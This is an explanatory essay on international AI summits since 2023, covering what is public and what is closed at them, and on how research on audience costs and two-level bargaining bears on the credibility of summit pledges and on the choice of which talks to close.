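# Public Statements and Private Talks at International AI Summits

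## What is public and what is closed at an AI summit

Britain held the first international AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi have followed. Heads of government and ministers attend, along with company executives, researchers and campaigners. The main product of each summit is a joint declaration that governments endorse. None of these declarations has been legally binding. Governments and companies also announce voluntary commitments, which are public pledges that no law enforces.

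Every AI summit has public and closed parts. Cameras film the speeches and the exhibition, and anyone can read the final text. Officials negotiate that text in private, and leaders and chief executives hold some of their talks in closed sessions. The press and public cannot attend these sessions, though someone may publish a summary afterwards. The host government decides whether each item on the programme is public or closed.

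### The series since 2023

The Bletchley summit was small and focused narrowly on the dangers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Seoul added innovation and inclusion to the agenda and produced two texts, one from leaders and one from a larger group of ministers. Paris shifted the focus to investment, jobs and the environment, and the United States and Britain declined to sign its statement. New Delhi, the first summit in a developing country, combined a leaders' meeting with a very large trade fair.

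| Summit | Dates | Host | Size | Main text | Endorsers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit | 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom (Bletchley Park) | 29 governments, counting the EU, and a handful of AI companies | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU |
| AI Seoul Summit | 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea, with the United Kingdom | Leaders of ten countries, plus a wider meeting of ministers | Seoul Declaration | 10 countries and the EU (27 and the EU for the ministers' statement) |
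| AI Action Summit | 10–11 February 2025 | France, with India | Over 1,000 participants from more than 100 countries | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet | 58 countries |
| AI Impact Summit | 16–21 February 2026 | India (New Delhi) | About 600,000 attendees; delegations from more than 100 countries | New Delhi Declaration | 92 countries and organisations, as of 2 March 2026 |
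| Geneva AI Summit | 21–22 June 2027 | Switzerland | | Joint declaration planned | |
| Title not yet announced | 2028 | United Arab Emirates | | | |

The size figures do not measure the same thing. The New Delhi attendance figure comes from Digital India's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), a government page, and must consist mostly of visitors to the trade fair. The IT minister put the number of these visitors at more than 500,000, according to News On AIR's *India AI Impact Summit 2026 concludes with strong global endorsement* (2026).

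Published counts of the New Delhi endorsers also differ, from 85 to 92, mostly because they were made on different dates. When India released the text on 21 February, The National's *New global AI declaration* (2026) reported 86 countries and two international organisations. India's IT ministry confirmed that total of 88, then added Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala to reach 91 by 24 February, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). On 2 March the ministry's number was 92, according to Lokmat Times' *India AI Impact Summit 2026 concludes with landmark global declarations* (2026). That is the latest official figure, although a government magazine still printed 91 in its issue for the second half of March, in New India Samachar's *The world adopted the New Delhi AI Declaration* (2026). The Embassy of India in Belgrade's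 *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 89 names, including Bangladesh but neither Costa Rica nor Guatemala, so the list was probably made in the few days between the counts of 88 and 91. Two of the 89 are organisations rather than countries, the EU and IFAD, the UN's fund for agricultural development.

### One summit from invitation to follow-up

The New Delhi summit is a convenient example because it is the most recent and the Indian government published much of its timetable. Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, announced it on 11 February 2025, the closing day of the Paris summit. That June IndiaAI, the government's AI programme, held online consultations with interested groups and invited written views from the public. India chaired all seven working groups that prepared the material, alongside co-chairs from abroad, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Global Technology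 Summit Innovation Dialogue 2025 Report*. Outsiders such as campaign groups can submit papers at this stage, but they are not in the room when officials decide what to do with those papers.

Sherpas, the officials who negotiate a summit's text and agenda for their leaders before the leaders meet, write the Declaration. Governments exchange drafts without publishing them. For example, the secretariat of the Council of the EU sent the Council's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) to the member states' telecommunications officials on 10 February 2026 marked LIMITE, which restricts who may receive it. The draft had already been revised, but it still had the placeholders A, B and C where the endorsing countries would be named.

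The text on the Belgrade embassy's site is almost word for word the same as that draft. It corrects a few grammatical errors and no longer has a blank for the number of countries. Officials had fixed the wording more than a week before the leaders' sessions of 18 and 19 February, and only the list of signatories was still open when the leaders met. NDTV's *85 countries rally behind New Delhi Declaration* reports that the leaders finalised the text in those sessions, which may be formally correct.

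The most visible day was 19 February. PMIndia's notice *PM to inaugurate India AI Impact Summit 2026 on 19 February* (2026) lists an opening ceremony at 9:40 with speeches by Modi, the French president, the UN secretary-general and industry leaders, a walk round the exhibition at 11, the Leaders' Plenary at noon and a roundtable with chief executives from 5:30. The organisers closed the venue to ordinary visitors for the day, which annoyed people who had registered. The public could therefore follow even the opening ceremony only by broadcast.

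The Leaders' Plenary in New Delhi, usually called the leaders' session at other summits, brought together heads of state, ministers and senior people from international organisations. It was partly another venue for public statements. IANS's *PM Modi clocks hectic, action-packed day at India AI Impact Summit* relays Modi's address to the plenary point by point. Switzerland's president, Guy Parmelin, used a session with Modi and the Brazilian president to announce that Geneva would host the 2027 summit, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026). A host can also close such a session after the opening remarks, and then the leaders may talk to one another instead of to the cameras.

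Leaders also meet in pairs. Modi met the leaders of the UAE delegation, the Netherlands, Switzerland and Greece that same day. Nobody outside the two delegations hears these bilateral meetings, but outsiders may get a readout, which is one government's published account of the meeting. Each government may publish its own, and the two need not match. The IANS account of Modi's talk with Dick Schoof, the Dutch prime minister, is typical. It reports that they exchanged views on AI and restated their commitment to a trade agreement between India and the EU, and it mentions no disagreement.

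The evening roundtable was the clearest case of a closed session. More than 50 business leaders took part, and IANS described a closed-door discussion of investment in India's digital economy, innovation and regulatory frameworks for new technology. The official account, in PMIndia's *PM highlights global commitment to responsible AI at CEO Roundtable* (2026), consists of a post on X in which Modi called the discussions "insightful and forward-looking" and mentioned responsible scaling, global collaboration and growth. The post doesn't mention regulation, the subject on which an outsider would most want to know what the companies asked for.

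A chair's summary is a fuller way to report on such a meeting. The chair publishes this account of the discussion on their own authority. Participants do not have to approve or sign it, so it can record their disagreements. The British hosts issued summaries of this type for the Bletchley roundtables.

The part most people saw was the trade fair, the India AI Impact Expo, which had more than 300 exhibitors. The Press Information Bureau's *India, Where the AI World Assembles* (2026) counts thirteen country pavilions. Companies timed their investment announcements to the week. New India Samachar lists $15 billion from Google for the city of Visakhapatnam, and at least $100 billion each from the Indian conglomerates Reliance Industries and Adani Enterprises.

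IndiaAI's *Agenda* scheduled the Declaration for Friday 20 February. The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, held the closing press conference that day with a junior minister and three officials, according to Digital India's *Nationwide Momentum in Chip Design as India Prepares Workforce for AI Age* (2026), but the government did not release the text. On Friday Vaishnaw spoke of a "huge consensus" and more than 70 signatories, said he hoped to pass 80, and declined to give details of the text, according to the AFP report in Arab News' *Global AI summit in India still without final statement* (2026). India released the Declaration late on Saturday, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Journalists therefore met the minister before they could read the Declaration, except those whose outlets had obtained the text another way. The trade publication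 MLex, for example, had obtained a draft from the EU's deliberations, according to its *India AI summit declaration calls for democratizing AI resources, trustworthy tech* (2026).

Follow-up overlaps with the next host's preparations. India kept adding endorsers for more than a week after its summit. Switzerland has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, as its delegate for Geneva and plans a series of preparatory events for governments, businesses, researchers and civil society, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister in charge, has six million francs to spend on the summit and wants a joint declaration that the United Arab Emirates would develop further in 2028, the newspaper Blick (2026) reported. Passing a text from host to host gives officials something to negotiate between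 summits, when few reporters are following.

### Closed, secret and confidential

People often use the word "secrecy" for three different things. A secret meeting is one whose existence the participants hide. The standard example is Henry Kissinger's trip to Beijing in July 1971, which the White House concealed until it was over. In a closed meeting, the participants keep the content private. Modi's roundtable with chief executives was closed but not secret, because his office had announced the hour, the type of guest and the subjects in advance. When a position is confidential, the identity of the person or government that holds it is hidden. For example, people may learn that a government objected to a paragraph in a draft without learning which government it was.

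The Chatham House Rule, named after the London policy institute that devised it, lets participants repeat what was said, but not who said it or who was present. A session under the Rule can therefore produce a detailed public account. In closed sessions without the Rule, participants may be free to name speakers afterwards, or may have promised to report nothing. If a host says only that a meeting is "private", participants do not know which of these terms applies, and are likely to speak as if they could be quoted by name.

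A summit can be open about its process (the discussion), its reasons (the grounds for a decision) or its outcome (the decision). AI summits normally publish the outcome, since a Declaration that nobody can read would be pointless. Published reasons are rarer, but a government can give them without opening the negotiation. Britain did so after the Paris summit, in a short statement saying that the text did not go far enough on global governance and national security. Opening the process would mean letting outsiders watch the sherpas at work or read their successive drafts. When people disagree about whether a summit was "transparent", often one side is talking about the outcome and the other about the process.

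### The audiences

Speakers at a summit address people outside the venue. Other governments study the Declaration and the speeches to learn what a rival or partner will accept. Some activities are aimed at voters at home, such as India's collection of 250,946 pledges of responsible AI use from citizens in 24 hours, a Guinness World Record. Investors look at the spending announcements, which in New Delhi came to over $200 billion by the government's count. Companies look for hints of regulation, and campaigners compare this year's promises with last year's.

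A public signal is a statement or act that a government or company means outsiders to see and that shows them what it intends. Part of its force comes from audience costs, the penalty a leader suffers with the public or allies for not following through on a public promise or threat. A government may send signals that look inconsistent because they are meant for different audiences. On the Friday of the New Delhi summit, Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." By Saturday night the United States had endorsed the Declaration. The two acts are compatible because the Declaration isn't binding. One reading is that the remark was meant for Americans and the endorsement for India.

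Some critics of these meetings want far more of the work done in public. Others think the useful conversations need fewer participants and less media coverage. A third group doubts that summits change much either way. AFP's report from New Delhi cited analysts who thought concrete commitments were unlikely, given the summit's breadth and the vague promises of earlier years. All three groups disagree partly about which parts of the work benefit from being public and which from being private, a choice the host has to make item by item.

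## Choosing what to promise in public

A government can publicly promise to report its AI incidents whether or not it intends to, so listeners learn nothing from the words alone. Game theorists call this cheap talk. A promise is more believable when the speaker would lose something by breaking it, so a host choosing what to put into speeches, pledges and the Declaration needs to know where that loss would come from. Most of the research on this concerns threats of war, which doesn't fit an AI summit well, but much of the reasoning is general.

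### Tying hands and sinking costs

The political scientist James Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994) supplied the standard account. It models a crisis as a war of attrition in which either of two leaders can attack, give way or raise the stakes at any point. Giving way brings audience costs, which rise the longer the public confrontation lasts. Leaders who care little about the dispute do best to give way early, while these costs are low, so a leader who stays in gives the rival some evidence of being serious. Fearon found that military strength and interests that were visible beforehand have no direct effect once the crisis begins, because leaders already weighed them when deciding whether to start it. The side with the stronger domestic audience is less likely to back down. Fearon expected this to favour democracies, where voters can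 remove a leader who has embarrassed them.

Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, separate two effects in this account, although they doubt that either matters much in practice. By risking the penalty, a leader shows others how much the issue matters. The statement can also lock in a leader who did not care enough before making it. Suppose a leader would lose 5 units by carrying out a threat and nothing by dropping it, and so would drop it. If the leader has made the threat on television and would now lose 8 units in support by dropping it, carrying it out becomes the better choice.

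Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two ways of making a signal costly. Leaders tie their hands when they create audience costs that they will bear later, and only if they fail to follow through. They sink costs when they incur them up front, for instance by mobilising troops. A government at an AI summit ties its hands when a minister announces on television that it will publish its AI incidents by a certain date. It sinks costs when it builds a testing laboratory before asking others to do the same. The money for the laboratory is spent whether or not the government keeps its word, so it does little to hold the government to it. The spending is useful mainly as evidence that the government cares, since a government that didn't would have kept the money.

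A government that ties its hands with a public promise loses nothing if it keeps the promise. This appeals to ministers with small budgets, and also to ministers who expect nobody to check. The investment figures that companies announced in New Delhi were closer to tied hands than to sunk costs, because a company that announces $100 billion has not yet spent it.

A government can signal commitment by spending money on something that also makes its promise easier to keep. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out that a government pays for mobilisation whether or not it fights, and that mobilisation also improves its chances if it does. Similarly, a government that hires staff for an incident-reporting office before the summit pays their salaries in any case, and having them in place makes reporting cheaper. For a host with some money to spend, this is probably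 the best kind of signal available.

### When a promise holds

A self-interested government will keep a promise when:

chance that outsiders notice a breach × penalty if they notice > gain from breaking the promise

Suppose a government has pledged to publish every serious AI incident its agencies learn about. Hiding one would spare it embarrassment and protect a national company, a gain of 10 units of political benefit. If outsiders find out, the government loses 30 units. With a 20% chance of detection, the expected loss is 0.2 × 30 = 6, less than the gain of 10, so the government hides the incident. With a 50% chance, the expected loss is 15, so the government reports it. The break-even point is a one-in-three chance of detection.

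A larger penalty would also work, but at 20% detection it would have to exceed 50. A host has little influence over how angry voters get, but it can make detection more likely, for instance by asking governments to report in a common format.

Wording also matters, because outsiders have to notice what happened and agree that it broke the promise. Suppose the chance that they notice is still 50%, but the pledge covers only "significant" incidents, and there is a 60% chance they will agree that this one counted. The combined chance is 30%, so the expected penalty falls to 9 and the government now hides the incident, even though the monitoring hasn't changed.

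The gain from hiding an incident also varies, and governments and companies have the most reason to hide the worst ones. If hiding a grave incident is worth 20, even a 50% chance of detection is too low to deter them, unless the penalty for concealment grows with the gravity of the incident. They can therefore keep a pledge to report for years while incidents are minor, then break it when a grave one occurs.

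### Do voters punish empty threats?

The penalty is the part researchers have studied most. In *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, Tomz (2007) ran experiments within public opinion surveys, asking respondents to read about an imaginary international crisis. In some versions their leader stayed out, and in others the leader escalated and then backed down. Tomz assigned the versions at random, along with details such as military strength and the interests at stake, so any systematic difference in approval came from the empty threat. Respondents thought worse of the leader who backed down. The effect appeared under a wide range of conditions and grew with the level of escalation. It was especially clear among politically active citizens, the people a government is most likely to hear from. Preliminary evidence suggested that respondents were concerned about the country's or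 the leader's international reputation.

A public promise can influence other governments only if they too expect the leader to lose support at home for breaking it. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026) tested this expectation on 1,404 Americans in October 2025 for *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*. Respondents imagined a foreign country in dispute with the United States over an American military base. In some versions its leader threatened to remove the base by force and then did nothing, and in others the leader made no threat. Respondents expected the leader's approval at home to be 28.6 percentage points lower after the empty threat than after no threat. The expected loss was 27.1 points for a democracy and 30.0 for a dictatorship, a difference that was not statistically significant. A threat also raised the share who thought an attack likely, by 21.8 points for the democracy and 23.7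 for the dictatorship.

That goes against Fearon's expectation that democracies have the advantage, and it is encouraging for a summit that includes both democratic and non-democratic governments. The respondents were members of the public, though, and trained officials may read a rival differently. Fearon uses Kennedy's televised speech during the Cuban missile crisis as an example, but Takei and colleagues acknowledge historical evidence suggesting that Khrushchev did not seriously consider American domestic politics.

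Voters may dislike a broken promise but dislike the consequences of keeping it even more. In *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, Trager and Vavreck (2011) objected that Tomz had shown that leaders lose support by backing down, but had not compared that loss with the support they would lose by going to war. They ran two large survey experiments that measured presidential approval after every possible outcome of a crisis, including war. The same comparison applies to any pledge. A minister will shelve a promised AI law if passing it would lose far more support than shelving it.

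### How often leaders really tie their hands

Snyder and Borghard looked for audience costs in crises since 1945, including Suez, the Cuban missile crisis and the Iran hostage crisis, and found hardly any. One reason is that leaders seldom make threats clear enough to be held to. They cite an older survey of twentieth-century crises by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, who found no case in which a threat committed a previously uncommitted leader. Leaders preferred to warn of unspecified "grave consequences", and the Eisenhower administration spoke of responding to aggression "at places and with means of our own choosing". After a warning like that, a leader can claim that the threat did not cover what the opponent did, that a token gesture fulfilled it, or that the response will come later. Summit declarations use similarly vague wording.

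Snyder and Borghard also found that the public cares more about the substance of a policy than about whether a leader's words match their deeds. They found no case in which a public that opposed the use of force punished its leader for failing to carry out a threat. The publics that did punish their leaders were already hawkish and had usually pressed for the threat.

Defenders of the theory reply that leaders who fear audience costs will avoid making threats they might have to abandon, so historians will find few leaders who suffered those costs. Snyder and Borghard agree that leaders avoid reckless bluffs, but they think leaders do so because empty threats are bad policy. These explanations are hard to tell apart in the historical record. A host doesn't need to choose between them, since under either one a leader who controls the wording will make promises that are hard to break.

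Other critics accept that survey respondents punish leaders who back down, but question why. A leader who threatens force and then backs down has been inconsistent, but has also made a threat, which a leader who stays out has not. Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, argue that audiences punish leaders both for going back on their word and for threatening force at all, and call the second penalty a belligerence cost. Nomikos and Sambanis (2019), in *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs*, similarly criticize earlier surveys and add that voters may simply think the leader incompetent.

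If part of the penalty in the military experiments was dislike of the threat itself, governments will face a smaller penalty for breaking an AI pledge, because nobody considers it belligerent to promise incident reports. The nearest military equivalent of an AI pledge may be a promise of restraint. Levy, McKoy, Poast and colleagues (2015), in *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory*, found that people punish a leader who promises to stay out of a conflict and then goes in, though less than one who backs down from a threat.

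### Promising in public to gain leverage

Leaders also make public promises to get a better deal. Suppose two governments are dividing 100 units of some benefit and would normally settle at 50 each. If one leader tells voters that anything under 60 would be a failure, accepting 50 becomes painful for that leader, and the other government may settle for 40 because it gets nothing without a deal. If both leaders make this promise, they need 120 units in total but have only 100 to divide, so either at least one of them breaks the promise or the talks deadlock.

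Bahar Leventoğlu and Ahmer Tarar analysed this trap in a 2005 article on public commitment before negotiations. Each side gains by making the promise whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither made one. *Public commitment in crisis bargaining* (Tarar and Leventoğlu 2009) showed that the tactic works even when each government knows everything about the other, so that the promise reveals nothing. When both sides use it in a military crisis, war becomes possible. Tarar and Leventoğlu see this as a reason for secret negotiations, and they warn that a leader who calls something indivisible may only be bargaining for a bigger concession.

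Conflicting public demands can lead to war. At a summit, they can lead to something much milder, such as a missing paragraph or a government that won't sign. For example, one minister might tell reporters that a reference to some subject is unacceptable while another says that a text without it would be worthless. A host can ask delegations to keep such conditions out of the press until the sherpas have agreed the wording, and to raise them in private, where they can also carry weight. In New Delhi, Kratsios publicly rejected global governance of AI only after officials had settled the text, when the remark could do little damage to the negotiation.

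Hosts can also weaken their own position by saying publicly what they want. Albert Rösti has already said that Switzerland wants a joint declaration from the Geneva summit. Every other delegation now knows that ending without one would embarrass the Swiss, and can ask for more in return for its signature.

### What carries over to AI pledges

The best evidence on non-binding pledges comes from climate policy. In late 2018, Tingley and Tomz asked 2,230 Americans to imagine a future in which their government had either joined the Paris climate agreement and pledged to cut emissions by 25%, or refused to join and made no pledge (*International commitments and domestic opinion*, 2019). The researchers explained that the agreement sets no legal or economic penalties. Respondents then chose between a 25% cut that would add $32 a month to household energy costs, a 10% cut that would add $10, and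 inaction, which would add nothing.

The pledge raised support for the 25% cut over inaction from 64% to 78%. It made a bigger difference when the alternative was the cheaper 10% cut, raising support for the 25% cut from 36% to 65%. In a follow-up that doubled the monthly cost of the 25% cut to $64, the pledge raised support for it over the 10% cut from 27% to 63%. At $128 a month, support rose from 19% to 45%.

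A further experiment with 1,248 people varied the size of the pledge.

| Share preferring | No pledge | 10% pledge | 25% pledge | 30% pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% cut over inaction | 64% | 76% | 78% | 69% |
| 25% cut over 10% cut | 36% | 28% | 65% | 57% |
| 10% cut over inaction | 74% | 84% | 75% | 71% |

People judged policies against the promised figure. A 10% pledge made a 10% cut look good enough, and left support for a 25% cut lower than if the government had promised nothing. Support for the 25% cut was also lower after a 30% pledge than after a 25% pledge, because neither policy on offer would have kept the 30% promise. Tingley and Tomz advise governments to pledge exactly what they hope to achieve. This conflicts with the habit in summit drafting of agreeing on something modest and calling it a first step.

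Outside criticism adds to the penalty. In *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*, Tingley and Tomz (2022) told 2,884 Americans that their government had pledged a 25% cut in emissions and had then cut them by 25%, by 5% or not at all. Half the respondents also read that many foreign countries had said the United States should be ashamed. Without foreign criticism, 17% approved of doing nothing, 64% approved of the 5% cut and 73% approved of the full cut. Delivering a fifth of the promised cut thus earned the government most of the approval it would have gained by delivering all of it. With criticism, approval of the 5% cut fell to 42%, while the other two figures barely moved. If foreign governments criticised only a government that fell short, making the full cut instead of the 5% cut would raise its approval by about 30 points, compared with 9 points if no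 one criticised it.

Governments can also reduce the damage from such criticism by apologising. When the imaginary government apologised and said it would do more, the loss from criticism of the 5% cut shrank from 22 points to 8. Nobody knows how often a government can repeat that apology before voters stop accepting it.

A penalty can therefore exist without a law, and this is the main finding that applies to AI. The experiments' treatment of detection does not apply, because the researchers told every respondent what the government had done. That is roughly realistic for a threat of war, since people can see whether troops were sent. But when an agency withholds an incident report, there is no such visible evidence, and reporters may need an insider or a technical expert to discover it. Potter and Baum (2010) argue in *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication*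 that audience costs depend on a free press even in foreign policy, because the public otherwise has no reliable way to learn how a leader's policy turned out. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2018), in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, also count press freedom among the main factors that determine the size of these costs.

The size of the penalty is also uncertain. Most voters have opinions on war and their energy bills, but probably not on the reporting of AI incidents. The climate surveys covered only Americans. Companies don't answer to voters, though their customers, employees and investors may react, and there is separate evidence on whether AI companies have kept their summit pledges. A government that breaks an AI pledge probably faces some penalty, but a smaller one than for a broken military threat, and only when someone well informed publicly objects.

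### Testing a draft pledge

A host can check whether a draft promise is specific and dated, whether outsiders can verify it, and whether somebody in particular will be watching. Each of these affects whether the promise meets the condition for holding. Specific wording makes people more likely to agree that a breach took place, and a date removes the excuse that action is still coming. Available evidence makes a breach more likely to be noticed. A known watcher raises that chance further and also brings the criticism that made partial compliance damaging in the shaming experiment.

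The draft pledge "We will work to improve the sharing of information on AI incidents" is so vague that no government could ever break it. A specific version would commit the government to publishing, by 31 March 2028, every incident in 2027 in which an AI system contributed to a death, a serious injury or the shutdown of an essential service. The government would give the date, place and type of system for each incident, so that hospitals, insurers and reporters could compare the list with what they know. The host could ask a university group or a parliamentary committee to publish that comparison before the 2028 summit in the United Arab Emirates, where ministers would have to answer questions about it.

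Fewer governments will sign the improved version, because leaders like to keep their options open. A text that suits 92 countries and organisations will rarely satisfy all four questions. A host can keep the broad Declaration and invite a smaller group to make the stricter promise alongside it. If a sentence in the Declaration fails the test and nobody will improve it, it is more honest to write that governments "agree that" reporting matters than that they "will" do something about it.

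## Choosing which talks to close

A minister who drops an opening demand in front of reporters faces immediate criticism at home, perhaps before getting anything in return. In private, the minister can ask what the other side would offer for dropping the demand, and keep the demand if the answer is disappointing. But privacy also lets ministers make concessions that their voters would have rejected. A host has to weigh these two effects for each item on the programme.

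### Every deal needs approval at home

*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes international negotiation as a two-level game. Leaders bargain with foreign governments at one table and with their own parliaments, ministries and interest groups at another, and a deal has to pass at both. Putnam uses "ratification" for any domestic decision needed to endorse a deal or carry it out, whether or not anyone votes. A declaration at an AI summit needs no parliamentary vote because it isn't binding, but a government that agrees to test AI models still needs a ministry to pay the testers and companies to hand over the models.

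Putnam calls the set of all agreements that would pass at home the win-set. Two governments can reach a deal only if their win-sets overlap, so large win-sets make agreement more likely. But a negotiator with a large win-set is easier to press for concessions. During the Panama Canal negotiations, the American secretary of state warned the Panamanians several times that sixty-seven senators would have to accept the treaty.

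Publicity tends to shrink win-sets, because it draws in people who would not much mind if the talks failed. Putnam thinks this happened on both sides of the Panama talks, and cites it as one reason most professional diplomats value secrecy. In 1919, Woodrow Wilson hoped publicity would help him. He toured the United States to rally supporters of the Versailles Treaty, but the Senate did not ratify it.

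Private talks also let leaders explain to each other what they could get approved at home. Before the Bonn economic summit of 1978, other governments wanted Jimmy Carter to lift price controls on American oil. Carter sent a senator to Bonn, then described the politics to Helmut Schmidt, the West German chancellor, in a long private conversation. He convinced Schmidt that immediate decontrol was impossible but that decontrol by 1981 could be done. Such conversations are useful because governments are bad at judging one another's domestic politics. According to Putnam, the negotiators at Bonn usually got it wrong.

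### Why watched negotiators hold out

*Open-door or closed-door?* (Stasavage, 2004) presents a game-theoretic model in which voters cannot be sure that their negotiator wants what they want. In the model, negotiators who know that the public is watching take uncompromising positions to prove their loyalty, and talks that could have succeeded break down. Negotiators who meet in private can compromise, but they can also act against the public's interests.

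An example with invented numbers shows why even a loyal negotiator would posture. Voters face 100 possible negotiators, of whom 80 are loyal and 20 are not. The disloyal ones accept every compromise, while the loyal ones accept only good compromises, which come up half the time. So 60 negotiators accept, 40 of them loyal, and the 40 who refuse are all loyal. Accepting even a good compromise in public therefore lowers voters' estimate of the chance that a negotiator is loyal from 80% to 67%, while refusing it raises the estimate to 100%. Disloyal negotiators will notice this and start refusing too, after which a refusal proves little, but accepting still looks suspicious. When the talks are closed, voters see only the result, which is weaker evidence about their own negotiator because it depends partly on how hard the other side pushed.

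Negotiators may also want to look competent. Fingleton and Raith's *Open Covenants, Privately Arrived At* models bargainers who differ in their ability to work out what the opponent wants. In the model, the less able ones bargain more aggressively in public than in private, to appear skilled.

### A deal that disappears in public

Two delegations are negotiating a testing threshold, which is a score on an agreed test of dangerous abilities. Companies should send any AI model that scores above the threshold to outside testers, so a lower threshold means more testing. Delegation A would like 30 and could accept anything up to 60. Delegation B would like 80 and could accept anything down to 50. Both could accept any threshold from 50 to 60.

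Suppose each side gets 30 units of benefit from a deal at its favourite number and loses one unit for every point it concedes. A's benefit reaches zero at 60 and B's at 50, so neither will concede beyond those numbers. If the talks are televised, each delegation also loses one unit of support at home per point conceded. Each point now takes away two units, so each side will concede at most 15 points instead of 30. A will accept 30 to 45 and B will accept 65 to 80, which leaves no number both would accept, even though neither has changed its view on testing.

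A much smaller penalty would have been enough. The favourite numbers are 50 points apart, so the delegations have to concede 50 points between them. If the public penalty per point is *p*, each can concede 30/(1 + *p*) points, and together they close the gap only if

60/(1 + *p*) ≥ 50, or *p* ≤ 0.2.

If the acceptable ranges had been wider, at 30–75 and 35–80, a deal would still have been possible at any penalty up to 0.8. Privacy therefore matters much more on subjects where governments only just agree than on those where they agree comfortably.

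A delegation may nevertheless want its own public to watch. If only A's voters are watching and the penalty is 0.5 a point, A can go no higher than 50. B can still come down to 50, so the only possible deal is 50, the end of the original overlap that A likes best. *Open- versus closed-door negotiations* reaches a similar result with a different, earlier model, in which constituents who can watch the talks can also call them off after a rejected offer. That makes the other side less likely to reject offers, so the constituents' negotiator can ask for more. If both delegations try this, they are back in the trap of conflicting public demands that Leventoğlu and Tarar described. A host's rule about cameras and briefings therefore needs to apply to everyone.

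Closing the talks can help even if the final threshold will be public, because it changes what voters compare the threshold with. People who follow live talks compare each concession with the opening demand, before they know what they will get in return, while people who read a finished text compare it with having no agreement. Putnam quotes an American congresswoman, Lynn Martin, who disliked parts of the 1986 tax reform but voted for it because the alternative was "the death of tax reform". Privacy reduces the penalty for conceding but doesn't remove it. If voters would reject even the finished deal, closed talks only postpone the failure. The American and Iranian governments both seem to have wanted the arms-for-hostages deal of the 1980s, but their negotiations collapsed as soon as they became public.

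### When the negotiator wants something else

The Bonn summit is Putnam's main example of successful bargaining, and it also involved a good deal of pretence. Schmidt agreed to a fiscal stimulus worth 1% of national output, Japan promised new efforts to reach 7% growth, and Carter promised to decontrol oil prices by the end of 1980. The governments kept virtually all of these promises. In public, Schmidt posed as reluctant to the end. Only close advisers suspected that he privately favoured the stimulus and had let foreigners push it through over the objections of the finance ministry and the central bank. American officials occasionally invited other governments to press Washington harder on oil.

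People who think the Bonn policies were wise will see skilful leadership, while those who think they were foolish will see leaders using a foreign negotiation to get round their opponents at home. Economists have since argued about which view is right. Putnam accepts that negotiators have their own aims, including popularity and policies they could not get adopted by ordinary means. Scholars also dispute how well the two-level account fits actual negotiations. Milne (2011), in *The 1968 Paris peace negotiations*, challenged it with archival research on the Vietnam talks.

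The testing example shows how closure can hurt the public. At a threshold of 55, A's public gains 5 units, and a loyal minister might well bring that home from closed talks. Another minister has a promise from a company that it will build a data centre in the minister's constituency if fewer models need testing. This minister agrees to 70, and the public ends up 10 units worse off than with no deal at all. In open talks, both ministers would have come home with nothing. Closing the doors therefore helps on average only if

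5 × chance of a loyal minister > 10 × chance of a disloyal one,

which requires the minister to be loyal more than two-thirds of the time.

Publishing the exact threshold lets parliament reject anything above 60, so the worst outcome for A's public is to gain nothing. The disloyal minister can still accept 60 when 55 was available, and no outsider can prove it. If the published text refers only to "appropriate thresholds", the danger of a large loss returns. A host who closes the drafting to outsiders therefore has a stronger duty to make sure the published text is precise.

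Leaders may also trade policy for prestige. Malis and Smith (2021) modelled bargaining over a diplomatic visit, which improves a leader's standing at home. When the bargaining is closed, a domestic challenger sees whether the visit happens but may never learn how much the leader conceded to get it. This allows leaders to trade concessions for visits, which always benefits the foreign power. A summit provides dozens of handshakes and bilateral meetings with powerful leaders in a single week, so leaders there probably face the same temptation.

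People left out of closed talks may also refuse to carry out the result. Putnam calls it involuntary defection when a government breaks its word because it couldn't get approval at home. In the trade talks of the 1960s, American negotiators promised to abolish a customs rule known as the American Selling Price, but Congress refused. In response, a 1974 trade act guaranteed a yes-or-no vote in Congress and set up private-sector committees to keep negotiators in touch with the affected industries. The committees also confronted those industries with the consequences of their own demands. They are a useful precedent for a host, because they brought informed critics closer to the talks without admitting the general public.

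### Can anyone believe a private message?

Governments put a great deal of work into private diplomacy. If promises were credible only because breaking them brings audience costs, private promises should be worthless, since no audience hears them. Reiter (2025) argues that states generally prefer flexible policies to tying their hands, which would give them a reason to look for other ways to be believed.

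In *Efficient Secrecy*, Kurizaki (2007) points out that the government receiving a threat has an audience too. Suppose one government threatens to end a joint research programme unless another hands over the results of a safety test. The second government would lose 10 units if the programme ended and 4 if it handed over the results. If the threat is public, giving way would also humiliate it, a further loss of 5 units, or 9 in all. It will give way to a public threat only if it thinks the threat is at least 90% likely to be genuine. If the threat is private, 40% is enough. A private threat that the other side half believes can therefore work as well as a public one that it believes completely.

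Kurizaki's historical case is the dispute over Alaska's border with Canada, whose foreign relations Britain handled. In 1903 Theodore Roosevelt privately let the British know that American troops would hold the border if arbitration failed. The British member of the tribunal sided with the Americans, and because the threat was private, Britain did not have to be seen yielding to it. The argument works best when a government can give way quietly, for example by dropping an objection to a draft paragraph.

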